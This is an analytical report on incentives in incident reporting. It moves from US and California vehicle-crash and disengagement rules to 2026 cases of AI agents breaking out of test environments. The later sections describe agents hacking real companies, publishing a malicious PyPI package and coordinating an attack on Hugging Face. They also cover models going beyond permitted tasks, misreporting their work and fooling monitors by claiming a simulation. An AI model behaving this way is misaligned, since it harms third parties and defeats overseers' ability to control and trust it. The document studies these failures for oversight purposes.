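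The order applies only to the companies NHTSA names in it. It named 108 in 2021, according to FreightWaves' *Questioning new federal crash data requirements*, and 106 in May 2026. These companies must report a crash on a public road if it had certain consequences and the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA narrowed the list of consequences in June 2025.

| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
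|---|---|---|
| Level 2 crashes | Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, tow-away, or involvement of a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same list without tow-aways |
| Minor ADS crashes | No minimum amount of damage | Damage probably above $1,000, or the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
| Months with no crashes | Companies had to report anyway | No report needed |

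Companies originally had one day to report a crash and ten days to update the report, according to Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). They now have five days to report serious crashes and until the middle of the following month to report minor ones. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes the end of the one-day deadline as part of an effort to streamline reporting.

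The new thresholds lower the number of reports without making any car safer. For example, a crash after which a Level 2 car is towed no longer counts if nobody went to the hospital and no air bag opened. It would have counted in 2024. Comparisons of totals from before and after June 2025 will therefore show some improvement that comes only from the new definition.

Classifying the reports also causes problems. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022), its first on Level 2 crashes, classified them by the system installed in the car, while NHTSA's current charts classify them by the system in use. A chart in the 2022 report omits one fatal crash because the company that reported it left a field blank.

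Reuters reported in late 2024 that one of the president-elect's transition teams wanted to scrap the order. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* recounts this and criticizes the 2025 changes for not meaningfully addressing underreporting by companies. NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep the order in its current form and plans to make it a permanent regulation.

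### Crashes the manufacturer never hears about

A company's duty to report begins when it has notice of a crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) defines notice as information from any source and in any form, including news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits, whether or not the company has verified it. But the company has no duty to look for crashes, or to gather more details about those it has reported.

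How much a company learns about crashes without looking for them depends on what its cars record and send. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately, while others record little and send nothing. When a car sends nothing, the manufacturer may hear of a crash only from the owner. Even then, the crash may go uncounted if the owner doesn't mention that driver assistance was on and the car kept no record of it. This is partly a failure of attribution rather than detection, since the driver and perhaps the police know there was a crash.

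NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with advanced data recording may report more crashes than one without it "simply due to the latter's reliance on conventional crash reporting processes". This is the same surveillance bias found in hospitals, where more ultrasound scanning detects more complications.

By May 15, 2022, twelve companies had reported 392 Level 2 crashes, with Tesla, Honda and Subaru reporting the most. The most common sources of information were data sent by the cars, and complaints and claims. The totals don't show whether a company ranked high because its system was worse, because more people used it, or because its cars sent more data.

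The count of severe crashes was also incomplete. Companies reported the severity of injuries for only 98 of the 392 crashes. Of those 98, 6 were fatal and 5 caused serious injuries. A car can transmit that an air bag has opened without transmitting whether anyone was hurt. The reports don't show how many of the other 294 crashes were serious.

Better data recording also brings a company more attention from the regulator, because NHTSA uses the reports to decide which crashes to follow up. NHTSA says the Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations. The added attention gives carmakers some reason to collect less data, but they also want crash data to improve their products and defend themselves in court. The difference in recording doesn't show that any company chose weak recording to keep its count low.

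### Why the totals cannot rank companies

NHTSA's estimates of how many reports it will receive each year show how several distortions combine.

| | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies expected to report | 67 | 43 |
| Serious crashes, due within five days | 2,810 | 3,704 |
| Minor crashes, due monthly | 2,615 | Not reportable |
| Total crash reports | 5,425 | 3,704 |
| Average per company | 81 | 86 |

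ADS vehicles have more reported crashes in total than cars with Level 2 driver assistance, even though far fewer of them are on the road. Nearly half the ADS reports concern minor crashes that a Level 2 manufacturer would not have to report. This difference in definitions inflates the ADS total, and anyone can correct for it by leaving those reports out. The ADS total then falls below the Level 2 total, although it still includes tow-aways.

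Weak detection is harder to correct. NHTSA expects ADS companies to monitor all their crashes routinely, whereas Level 2 manufacturers miss an unknown number of theirs. The agency also expects to need updates on 9% of serious Level 2 crashes but only 4% of serious ADS crashes, which suggests that ADS companies know more when they first report.

Without mileage, crash totals can't be compared fairly, even between companies that detect every crash. Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose one robotaxi company drives 50 million miles and reports 100 crashes, while another drives 5 million miles and reports 20. The first looks five times worse on totals alone, although it had 2 crashes per million miles and the second had 4.

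In 2026, NHTSA rejected requests to add mileage to the crash reports. It says the reporting order is an early warning system for defects and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It also says it can ask for mileage when it investigates. This is reasonable for finding defects, because an engineer may learn more from a description of one strange crash than from a rate. But NHTSA publishes the reports with the companies' names, so anyone can add them up and rank the companies anyway.

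### California's count of takeovers

California's measure depended even more on human judgment. For companies with testing permits, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as the automated mode switching off when "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when the test driver had to take over immediately for safety.

Companies had to decide whether safety had required a takeover. If a test driver saw children near a crossing and took the wheel, though the car might well have stopped by itself, a narrow reading of the old rule would treat the takeover as a precaution and not count it. Yet the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, its 2026 explanation of the new rules, describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". This description is wider than the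 definition in the regulation, so two companies could have counted differently in good faith.

The choice of roads can affect the count as much as the definition of a takeover. Suppose a car needs one takeover every 1,000 miles in a busy city and one every 20,000 miles on a freeway. In 100,000 miles of testing, its developer would record about 100 takeovers if all the driving were in the city and about 5 if it were all on the freeway.

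| | Mostly city | Mostly freeway |
|---|---|---|
| City miles | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Freeway miles | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Takeovers | 81 | 24 |
| Miles per takeover | 1,235 | 4,167 |

The same car looks more than three times as good when it drives mostly on the freeway. Dividing takeovers by mileage doesn't correct for this, because freeway miles differ from city miles. If the developer also decides that two-thirds of the city takeovers were only precautions, the city count drops from 81 to about 28 without any change in the driving.

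Test drivers are there to notice trouble early and step in, but counting takeovers also gave companies a reason to prefer drivers who waited, which could make testing more dangerous. Under the DMV's broad description of the old rule, a company that told its drivers to take over at the first doubt would have reported more disengagements than one that told them to wait.

When the DMV proposed to expand disengagement reporting in 2025, automated driving companies jointly opposed it with a related argument, that takeovers often happen for routine or discretionary reasons and have little to do with safety. Companies with unflattering numbers would want to believe this, but the DMV accepted the argument and dropped the reports. *AB3061*, a bill from the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session, would have expanded reporting to cover disengagements by vehicles in commercial service as well as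 those in testing.

### What California counts instead

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the new rules the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. Each month, companies testing with a human driver must report the system failures that made the driver take over. A system failure is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. For cars without a driver, companies instead report immobilizations, in which the car gets stuck.

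They must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. An event counts if the car slows by at least 3 meters per second while braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second. The car's instruments can measure this, so nobody has to decide whether the braking was justified. The DMV chose the threshold partly to exclude harmless maneuvers, because it feared that counting them would mislead the public about safety.

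Companies must still judge what counts as a system failure. If the software runs as designed but misreads a junction, one company might call this a malfunction and another might not. The DMV's list of possible causes includes software problems, other road users, weather and construction, which suggests that it wants the term read broadly. Companies must also give the coordinates of each failure, so officials can at least see what kind of road it happened on.

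The state has dealt more fully with missing mileage. Companies must report the miles they test each month, with separate totals for driving with and without a human at the wheel. If they had no system failures in a month, they must say so. A written zero is easier to challenge later than silence, although a company that hasn't looked for failures can still report zero. NHTSA dropped its own version of this requirement in 2025.

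These numbers can affect a company's business. A company that wants to expand its driverless testing must submit its past year of system failures, crash reports and braking events. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that the department can now limit a fleet's size, speed or location for safety reasons. Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the DMV barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after recent incidents. Because the ban followed particular incidents, it shows that discovered problems can lead to restrictions, but not that the DMV punishes high totals.

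### Lobbying is not the same as looking less

The companies' campaign against disengagement reports shows that they cared which events the state counted. The campaign succeeded, and a company that can get an unflattering measure abolished has less need to change how it drives to improve its results. But lobbying isn't evidence that a company told its test drivers to take over less often or moved its cars to easier roads.

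Choosing easier roads would be weak evidence that the published takeover count had changed a developer's behavior, because a cautious developer starts on simple roads for safety, and its takeover rate improves as a side effect. A stronger test would compare the same car on similar roads in California and in a state that doesn't publish takeovers. If drivers took over less readily in California, and internal instructions showed that managers had the published count in mind, that would be good evidence that the count had changed behavior.

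### Crashes have witnesses

A carmaker with poor data recording can miss crashes, but serious ones rarely go unnoticed by others. The other driver knows, the police may write a report, and an insurer may receive a claim. NHTSA also checks companies' reports against police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. The company therefore has less to gain from not knowing about a serious crash.

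Outsiders can see less of what a car's automation did than the manufacturer can. A police officer can measure skid marks without knowing whether driver assistance was on, and the manufacturer may hold the only record that shows whether it was. Hugging Face similarly lacked information about its break-in until OpenAI traced the agents.

Takeovers during testing are much harder for outsiders to see than crashes. If a test driver steps in and nothing gets hit, there is no victim, police report or insurance claim, and the only record belongs to the company. Most misbehavior inside an AI developer's own systems is similarly hard to see from outside. An agent that tries a forbidden login during a training run and fails may leave no trace outside the developer's logs.

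## The 2026 searches of AI agents' logs

Some AI incidents leave traces outside the developer's logs. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which noticed the intrusion. The news led Anthropic to search its stored test transcripts for similar cases. Anthropic published how many transcripts it had searched and what it had found, and later reported what its first search had missed, so outsiders can see how the number of incidents it detected changed as it searched more.

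### The break-in that set off the searches

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had isolated the agents' test environment from the internet, but that the agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the agents turned a package repository (a store of software components) into a message board, found login credentials exposed online and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in five days.

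Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced it on July 16. OpenAI identified its own agents as responsible and disclosed this on July 21. The incident therefore counts as one found by an outside party.

### Anthropic's first search

Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company was checking whether its model Claude had ever reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides secret information (the flag) on a machine and tells the model to break in and retrieve it.

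Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. On the first day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents. All three took place in test environments built by Irregular, an outside company that several AI developers use. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

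In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name in four runs. It got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

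The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations by the time it published its account on July 30, and neither had noticed anything. A company can be hacked for months without knowing, so the chance that outsiders will find an AI incident (q in the first section's inequality) can be low even when the incident has a victim.

### Why nobody had looked earlier

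Anthropic already had the transcripts and found the three incidents about a day after it started looking. The effort of searching alone can't easily explain why it hadn't looked before.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run in vendors' environments. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for the rest it generally ran automated reviews afterward on only a sample of transcripts. In its July account, the company noted that a test environment with only fictional targets may appear low-risk. If its staff thought so, they would have put d in the inequality, the chance that a search would find anything, close to zero.

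Anthropic says that by spring 2026 its teams were producing training environments (the simulated tasks on which it trains its models) faster than its systems could check them. In April it froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating. Human reviewers had dismissed some of the automated monitors' warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

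Overwork and misplaced confidence can therefore keep the number of detected incidents low even when nobody fears a bad score. An outsider who sees only that a developer searched too little can't tell which of these was the cause. Anthropic's explanation is also self-reported, and the company would have little reason to admit that it had preferred not to know about misbehavior.

OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic reasons to search. It showed that agents could escape test environments, which raised d, and that a victim could notice, which raised q. It may also have lowered F, the penalty for an incident the company finds itself, because the second company to admit a problem may attract less blame than the first.

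### The incident the first search missed

In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, which it had asked to review the incidents, Anthropic found a batch that its July search had missed. The runs in this batch also had internet access, and a scan of them found a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026).

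In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. The model then tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and it tried to give up seven more times. It eventually broke into a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information.

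The July search relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts because there were so many and Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly. It missed the January case because it never reached the batch of transcripts that contained it.

Anthropic's July account described the 141,006 runs as those in which Claude could have obtained internet access, which readers would naturally have taken to mean all such runs. But the access was a mistake, so Anthropic presumably couldn't just look up which runs had it. Coverage is hard to calculate when a developer may not know which activity is relevant until it has searched.

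The outside review by METR helped to find the fourth incident before METR had examined anything, because Anthropic's staff checked records that their own search had passed over while they were preparing material for it. The July count was already public, and a company that cared only about keeping it low could have given METR just the transcripts it already had.

### The search of 481 million transcripts

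After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including all those of its Frontier Red Team, many tests unrelated to hacking, and records from training. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again, and Anthropic reports no others of similar or worse severity.

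The design avoids the weakness of the July search, because a crude filter can go through every transcript without anyone deciding in advance which tests had internet access. But a filter for signs of internet access will miss misbehavior that stays inside a test environment, such as fabricated results. The search is therefore reassuring about break-ins at outside organizations but much less informative about other kinds of incident.

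AI reviewers can also be misled by the reasoning of the model they review. Anthropic tested part of its existing transcript monitoring on the first three incidents. On the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only around 1% of the model's actions, because the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident that most worried the company.

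The search of 481 million transcripts used a different reviewer from that monitor and did find the Mythos 5 incident again. Finding four known cases is still a limited check, because all four were break-ins that began in one vendor's environments. Estimating what a search has missed requires a broader set of test cases.

### How many incidents were there?

Anthropic's figure of four depends on several choices about what to count, including whether to count incidents or runs. The four incidents took place in seven runs, because Anthropic treated the four attacks on the same company as one incident.

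The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted differently when it reported on its own tests on August 4. It counted 17 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic called the whole episode "an incident" in its August post, so the same events could add 1, 9 or 17 to a total.

The count depends even more on how severe a case must be to be included. Anthropic's review of its recent internal tests found cases of models using gaps in their test environments without compromising any outside system. None of these is among the four. Anthropic also used AI classifiers to look for training episodes in which a model recognized a rule, argued its way around it and then broke it. The classifiers flagged 2% of episodes late in Mythos 5's training. If every such breach counted as an incident, Anthropic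 would have about 20,000 per million episodes at that rate, assuming the classifiers were right.

Most of these events would be trivial. In one, a model force-quit a program against its instructions because it reasoned that the grader would look only at the final file. Counting such events alongside break-ins would make the total useless to the public, but leaving them out means someone at the company has to decide which events are serious enough to count.

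The choice of denominator can change the rate enormously.

| What was counted | Transcripts or runs examined | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents, July search | 141,006 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 incidents, wider search | About 481 million | 1 in 120 million |
| 9 runs with unsanctioned actions, AISI | 43 | About 1 in 5 |

Anthropic's rate fell by a factor of more than 2,500 between the first two rows, even though it had found an additional incident. The wider search included many transcripts of activity where a break-in was never likely. Those transcripts were worth searching but don't belong in the denominator of a break-in rate. AISI's rate is high partly because AISI deliberately gave the models internet access, which gave them a chance to do harm in every run.

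A developer that wanted to look safe could inflate its denominator in this way, and this would count as an improvement under a rule that rewarded developers for the number of transcripts they examined. Anthropic didn't present its results as a rate, and the calculation shows only how misleading such a rate would be.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

On July 30, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and an alignment failure occurs when the model's own behavior departs from what its developer intended. Anthropic argued that Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise because it had been told it was in a simulation. The main evidence was the models' written reasoning.

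By August 31, the company also blamed two alignment problems, which its September report examined in detail. One was biased reasoning, the company's term for a model interpreting evidence in ways that justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

The researchers tested these explanations by resampling, which means restarting the model partway through a transcript, often after changing what it has just read. Their results for Mythos 5 make the simulation explanation look much weaker:

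- They showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model's reasoning had clearly done so for about 1% of its actions.
- At the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, they added stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way.
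- They told the model outright that a server was live on the public internet. It then stopped trying to upload the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

The report also weakened one reason Anthropic had given in July for cautious optimism. Anthropic's newest model, the unreleased research model, had stopped once it realized its target was real. When researchers replayed the run from the point where the model had backed away, it backed away again only about 5.5% of the time, so the original good outcome may have been luck.

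Opus 4.7 responded more to being told that access was not permitted than to evidence that the target was real. Its reasoning had plainly described the target as a real company. It acted against the target in about 69% of unmodified replays, and adding a record of the company's age had almost no effect on how often it continued. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and a firmer prohibition in the instructions reduced it to zero.

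Anthropic wrote in September that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said. It said it had limited its first analysis so that it could disclose quickly. This is a problem for any reporting system, because the first account of an incident is likely to be the least reliable and the most widely read. If the company writes that account, it is also likely to err in the company's favor.

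In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to a badly configured test, so it could have argued that its count of alignment failures was close to zero. By September, the same incidents clearly belonged in the count. Investigating known incidents further can therefore raise a developer's count, just as finding new ones can, which gives a developer judged by that count a reason to stop at its first explanation. Anthropic kept investigating and published a less flattering explanation.

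### What outside investigators have added

Anthropic's agreement with METR covers all four incidents. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The investigation was to run for eight weeks at first and could be extended if both sides agreed.

METR has since published other work on Anthropic. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's August risk report. The reviewers worked only from the risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions. In November, METR reported on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own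 development?* notes that this report is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents.

METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents yet, so Anthropic is the only source for the revised explanation of their causes and for the statement that the wider search found nothing else as serious.

OpenAI also let two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate how its agents had behaved during the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26, about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. One critic praised the investigators but objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation.

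METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of AI misbehavior. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish, among other things, which models were involved, under what conditions and with what safeguards. With that information, an investigator could assess whether a developer detected little misbehavior because its systems behaved well or because its monitoring was weak.

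### Four developers and one vendor

Irregular had tested models from other developers too. In September, it confirmed that break-ins disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were part of the same issue, and that it had told the affected developers in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes how slowly the public learned of this.

Anthropic was the first to disclose its incidents, in a detailed post on July 30. By August, incidents at OpenAI and Meta were also public, and TNW had reported that one testing vendor was behind all three companies' cases. Meta's model had hacked a real third-party service. OpenAI said a misunderstanding with the vendor, Irregular, had left the test systems connected to the internet while its models had been told they were in a simulation. This was separate from the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's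 agents had broken out of their test environment.

Google's case was the last to become public. On September 18, seven weeks after Anthropic's post, Bloomberg reported that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during testing in May. Google confirmed this and described the break-ins as inadvertent. Irregular says it had told the companies before Anthropic's post.

The order of events suggests that Anthropic's search led to the discovery of the other cases. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the misconfiguration until Anthropic's review. It notified Irregular on July 27, and Irregular told the other developers before the end of the month. If that is how they learned, Anthropic's search raised its competitors' counts as well as its own. The other three would have needed to do little searching themselves, because Irregular had told them where to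 look.

Shared vendors therefore weaken the incentive not to look. A developer that avoids searching its own transcripts may still learn of an incident because a competitor searched, and the vendor may know that the developer has been told. This raises q in the inequality.

The model in the January incident had found the same route to the internet as the research model in the third incident, so at least one opening had existed for months before the May tests in which Gemini broke out. Anthropic found the January incident only by searching further. It is unclear from the public totals how far back Google, Meta or OpenAI searched, so Anthropic's four incidents don't establish that its models were the most dangerous.

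### What partial monitoring can miss

OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of the cases it disclosed. That share is usually enough to catch behavior that recurs often. If a model does the same thing in 20 transcripts, a random 20% sample has about a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

Sampling works badly for rare, serious events such as break-ins at outside organizations. Suppose a developer had the same four incidents as Anthropic and examined a random 20% of its transcripts. Each of the three incidents that took place in a single run would have a 20% chance of being in the sample. The incident that took place in four runs would have a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of having at least one run in the sample. On average, the sample would include about 1.2 of the four incidents, and a monitor might still miss them.

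Penalizing a model during training whenever a monitor catches it may also teach the model to avoid the monitor and keep misbehaving. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalizing models for what they wrote in their reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring. Anthropic says it modified the classifier in its training environments to avoid encouraging models to evade it. Regulators have a similar problem with developers, since penalties for detected misbehavior can reduce how much of it is detected.

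### Incidents that outsiders found first

Outside researchers also found incidents that OpenAI had not made public. In one, agents had left posts on a dormant wiki, which OpenAI confirmed after an outside report exposed it. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite another, in which an independent laboratory found that agents had probed public data providers for security weaknesses when ordinary retrieval failed. The probing had happened as early as March, months before the Hugging Face attack.

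The chance that outsiders discover misbehavior depends partly on what the agents touched. Posts on a wiki stay visible to anyone, and a data provider may keep records of unusual requests, but a failed attempt to cheat inside a sealed environment leaves no record that outsiders can see. If developers fear being exposed by outsiders more than they fear the consequences of their own findings, they have more reason to search the activity outsiders can see than the rest.

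An outside discovery doesn't prove that the developer failed to look. OpenAI could have known about the wiki posts and decided that they didn't need disclosing. It was describing a disclosure problem when it said that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting such behavior, and it promised a disclosure framework within weeks. Anthropic is also setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behavior, with criteria for what to report and when.

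Such rules could make companies' reports more consistent and harder to delay. But a deadline that depends on when the developer finds an incident puts no pressure on a developer that hasn't searched. It could even discourage searching, because the developer would have to report each incident it found by a deadline.

### Did searching cost Anthropic more than silence?

Anthropic's search brought it unwelcome attention. Fortune described the company as the second major AI lab that month to disclose that its technology had carried out real-world hacks. That description grouped an incident found by the victim with three that Anthropic had found through its own search, although the article did explain how Anthropic had found them. When Anthropic reported a fourth case, SecurityWeek's headline, *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, mentioned both the search and the "rogue"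 model. A reader who skims such headlines will remember that Claude was involved in four incidents but may not remember that Anthropic found them by looking.

The company also paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers and briefly paused its own. It halted higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some remained paused at the end of August. It's not clear that these interruptions should count as penalties for disclosure, because they gave Anthropic time to fix real faults. During the pauses, it built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, moved high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and asked outside testers to follow stricter rules. These repairs are part of B, the gain from fixing what a search finds.

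Google, by contrast, stayed out of the coverage for seven weeks. After Google confirmed its break-ins, Irregular said that all four companies' cases came from the same issue. Constantin argued that this turned what had looked like four companies losing control of their models into a story about managing suppliers. Google thus benefited from an explanation that wasn't public when Anthropic disclosed. But Google also drew criticism, in the same article's headline, for being the last to disclose.

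The episode shows that a company could stay quiet for weeks while a competitor got the attention, but not that Google benefited from disclosing late. A fair comparison would have to account for more than timing, including how serious each company's incidents were and how much detail it published. Anthropic gave journalists far more to write about, with named models, a timeline and a transcript of the PyPI attack. It also isn't known whether Google chose its timing with publicity in mind or was still investigating.

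### Why companies searched anyway

The strongest evidence against a simple version of the incentive is that Anthropic searched at all. No clear legal duty required it to reread old test transcripts, and the break-ins might never have become public, because the victims it had reached hadn't noticed them. Anthropic still told the victims and published the results within eight days of starting the search. After that first search produced bad news, it searched a far larger set of transcripts.

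Companies had also cooperated with outside scrutiny before the Hugging Face break-in. In May, METR published what it called the first cross-industry assessment of risks from misaligned AI agents used inside AI companies. The report included the list of 44 incidents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a large amount of non-public information, according to The Decoder.

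Several motives could outweigh a penalty for bad news. Some of Anthropic's employees surely wanted to find and fix the problem. The company also benefited from finding the incidents through its own search, because a company can present a search as a sign of responsibility, at least when a competitor has just had a worse incident. Anthropic's July post contrasted its proactive review with OpenAI's case, and noted that Claude had used an open connection while OpenAI's models had exploited a new vulnerability.

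Anthropic also had a policy reason to admit to incidents. It argues that AI companies should coordinate on slowing development, and its September report gives the difficulty of making models behave reliably as one reason. Admitting to incidents supports that argument. A developer that opposed such a slowdown would lose more by publishing the same facts, so Anthropic's behavior may not predict what other companies would do.

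The timing of Anthropic's search fits the incentive better than the decision to search does. Anthropic had kept transcripts of the April incidents for about three months and of the January incident for longer, but it began its large search only after a competitor's agents had made news. The search became attractive when the chance of finding something looked higher and staying silent looked riskier, as the inequality predicts. However, a company with no concern for its reputation could have done the same after learning of a danger it had underestimated.

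To test whether penalties discourage searching, researchers would need to know how much each developer searched before July, how much it searches now and whether it cuts back after bad publicity. They would also need this information from companies that published nothing. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that their record of the 2026 incidents includes only those that were disclosed. A developer that decided not to search its logs in July would have no findings to publish, so it would look the same as one whose agents had behaved well.

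A published search that finds nothing is more informative than no published search, because it shows that somebody looked. At the end of August, METR (2026) announced that it had made an initial scan of its own evaluations and had no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party. METR promised more detail, so this result is provisional.

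## Pre-release testing: what red-teaming finds and what the finding costs

Anthropic searched its logs for misbehavior that had already happened. Red-teamers try to provoke misbehavior before customers can use the model, and developers publish some of the results in system cards. The developer usually writes the tests, decides how many to run, scores the results and chooses what to publish. If the results are bad, the developer may have to delay a product.

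### Why rates from different system cards don't compare

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates the range of tests. OpenAI tested whether the model obeys restrictions and warnings, and whether it deceives users about its coding work or when its search tool is broken. In another test, OpenAI planted a honeypot, a forbidden shortcut meant to tempt the model, among hard hacking problems. It also simulated deployment with its staff's traffic on Codex, its coding tool, to forecast misbehavior. AISI and Apollo Research, an outside research group, ran their own alignment tests.

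Many such tests produce a rate, but different companies' rates may not be comparable, because a rate depends partly on how many times the tester tries each scenario. Suppose two testers examine the same model, which breaks a certain rule in 2% of attempts. The first tries each scenario once and will report a rate of 2%. The second tries each scenario 50 times, counts the scenarios in which the model broke the rule at least once, and will report about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

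How much misbehavior a test finds also depends on its prompts. If half of one company's scenarios offer the model a way to cheat and only a tenth of another's do, the first company will find about five times as much cheating in the same model. Scorers also differ in what they count. One might count a harmful plan that the model later drops, while another might count only the harmful actions it completes.

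A company that writes tougher tests and tries harder will therefore publish worse numbers. Comparing rates within a single company is more useful, provided it runs the same tests the same way on its old and new models. OpenAI made such a comparison before deciding what to do with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it said it had shelved the release because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, in some internal tests the model had not accurately disclosed what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back.

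Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the newspaper did not name the evaluations.

The model had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The two changes may well be connected, because an agent that pushes past obstacles will sometimes push past limits too. Jain said the right balance was hard to find. A developer that had tested only whether the model finished its tasks would have seen only the improvement.

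The most direct consequence was delay. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). If that model replaced 6.1, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October OpenAI had planned to release 6.1. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so it lost only the extra business that a better model would have brought. The news reports include no estimate of that loss.

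OpenAI also got headlines about a deceptive model the day before its annual developer conference, while it was competing with Anthropic for business customers. It had already disclosed a series of break-ins by its agents that summer, so it's hard to say how much this decision added to the damage.

OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the problems and use further training to reward the correct behavior, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

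At least one of the problems seems to have survived in some form. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's summary of its tests on GPT-6.2 Astra and a more efficient model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the summary, both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, which is close to one of the complaints against 6.1. The press reports on 6.1 gave no scores, so readers can't tell from them whether 6.2 was much better or whether OpenAI had accepted a similar fault the second time.

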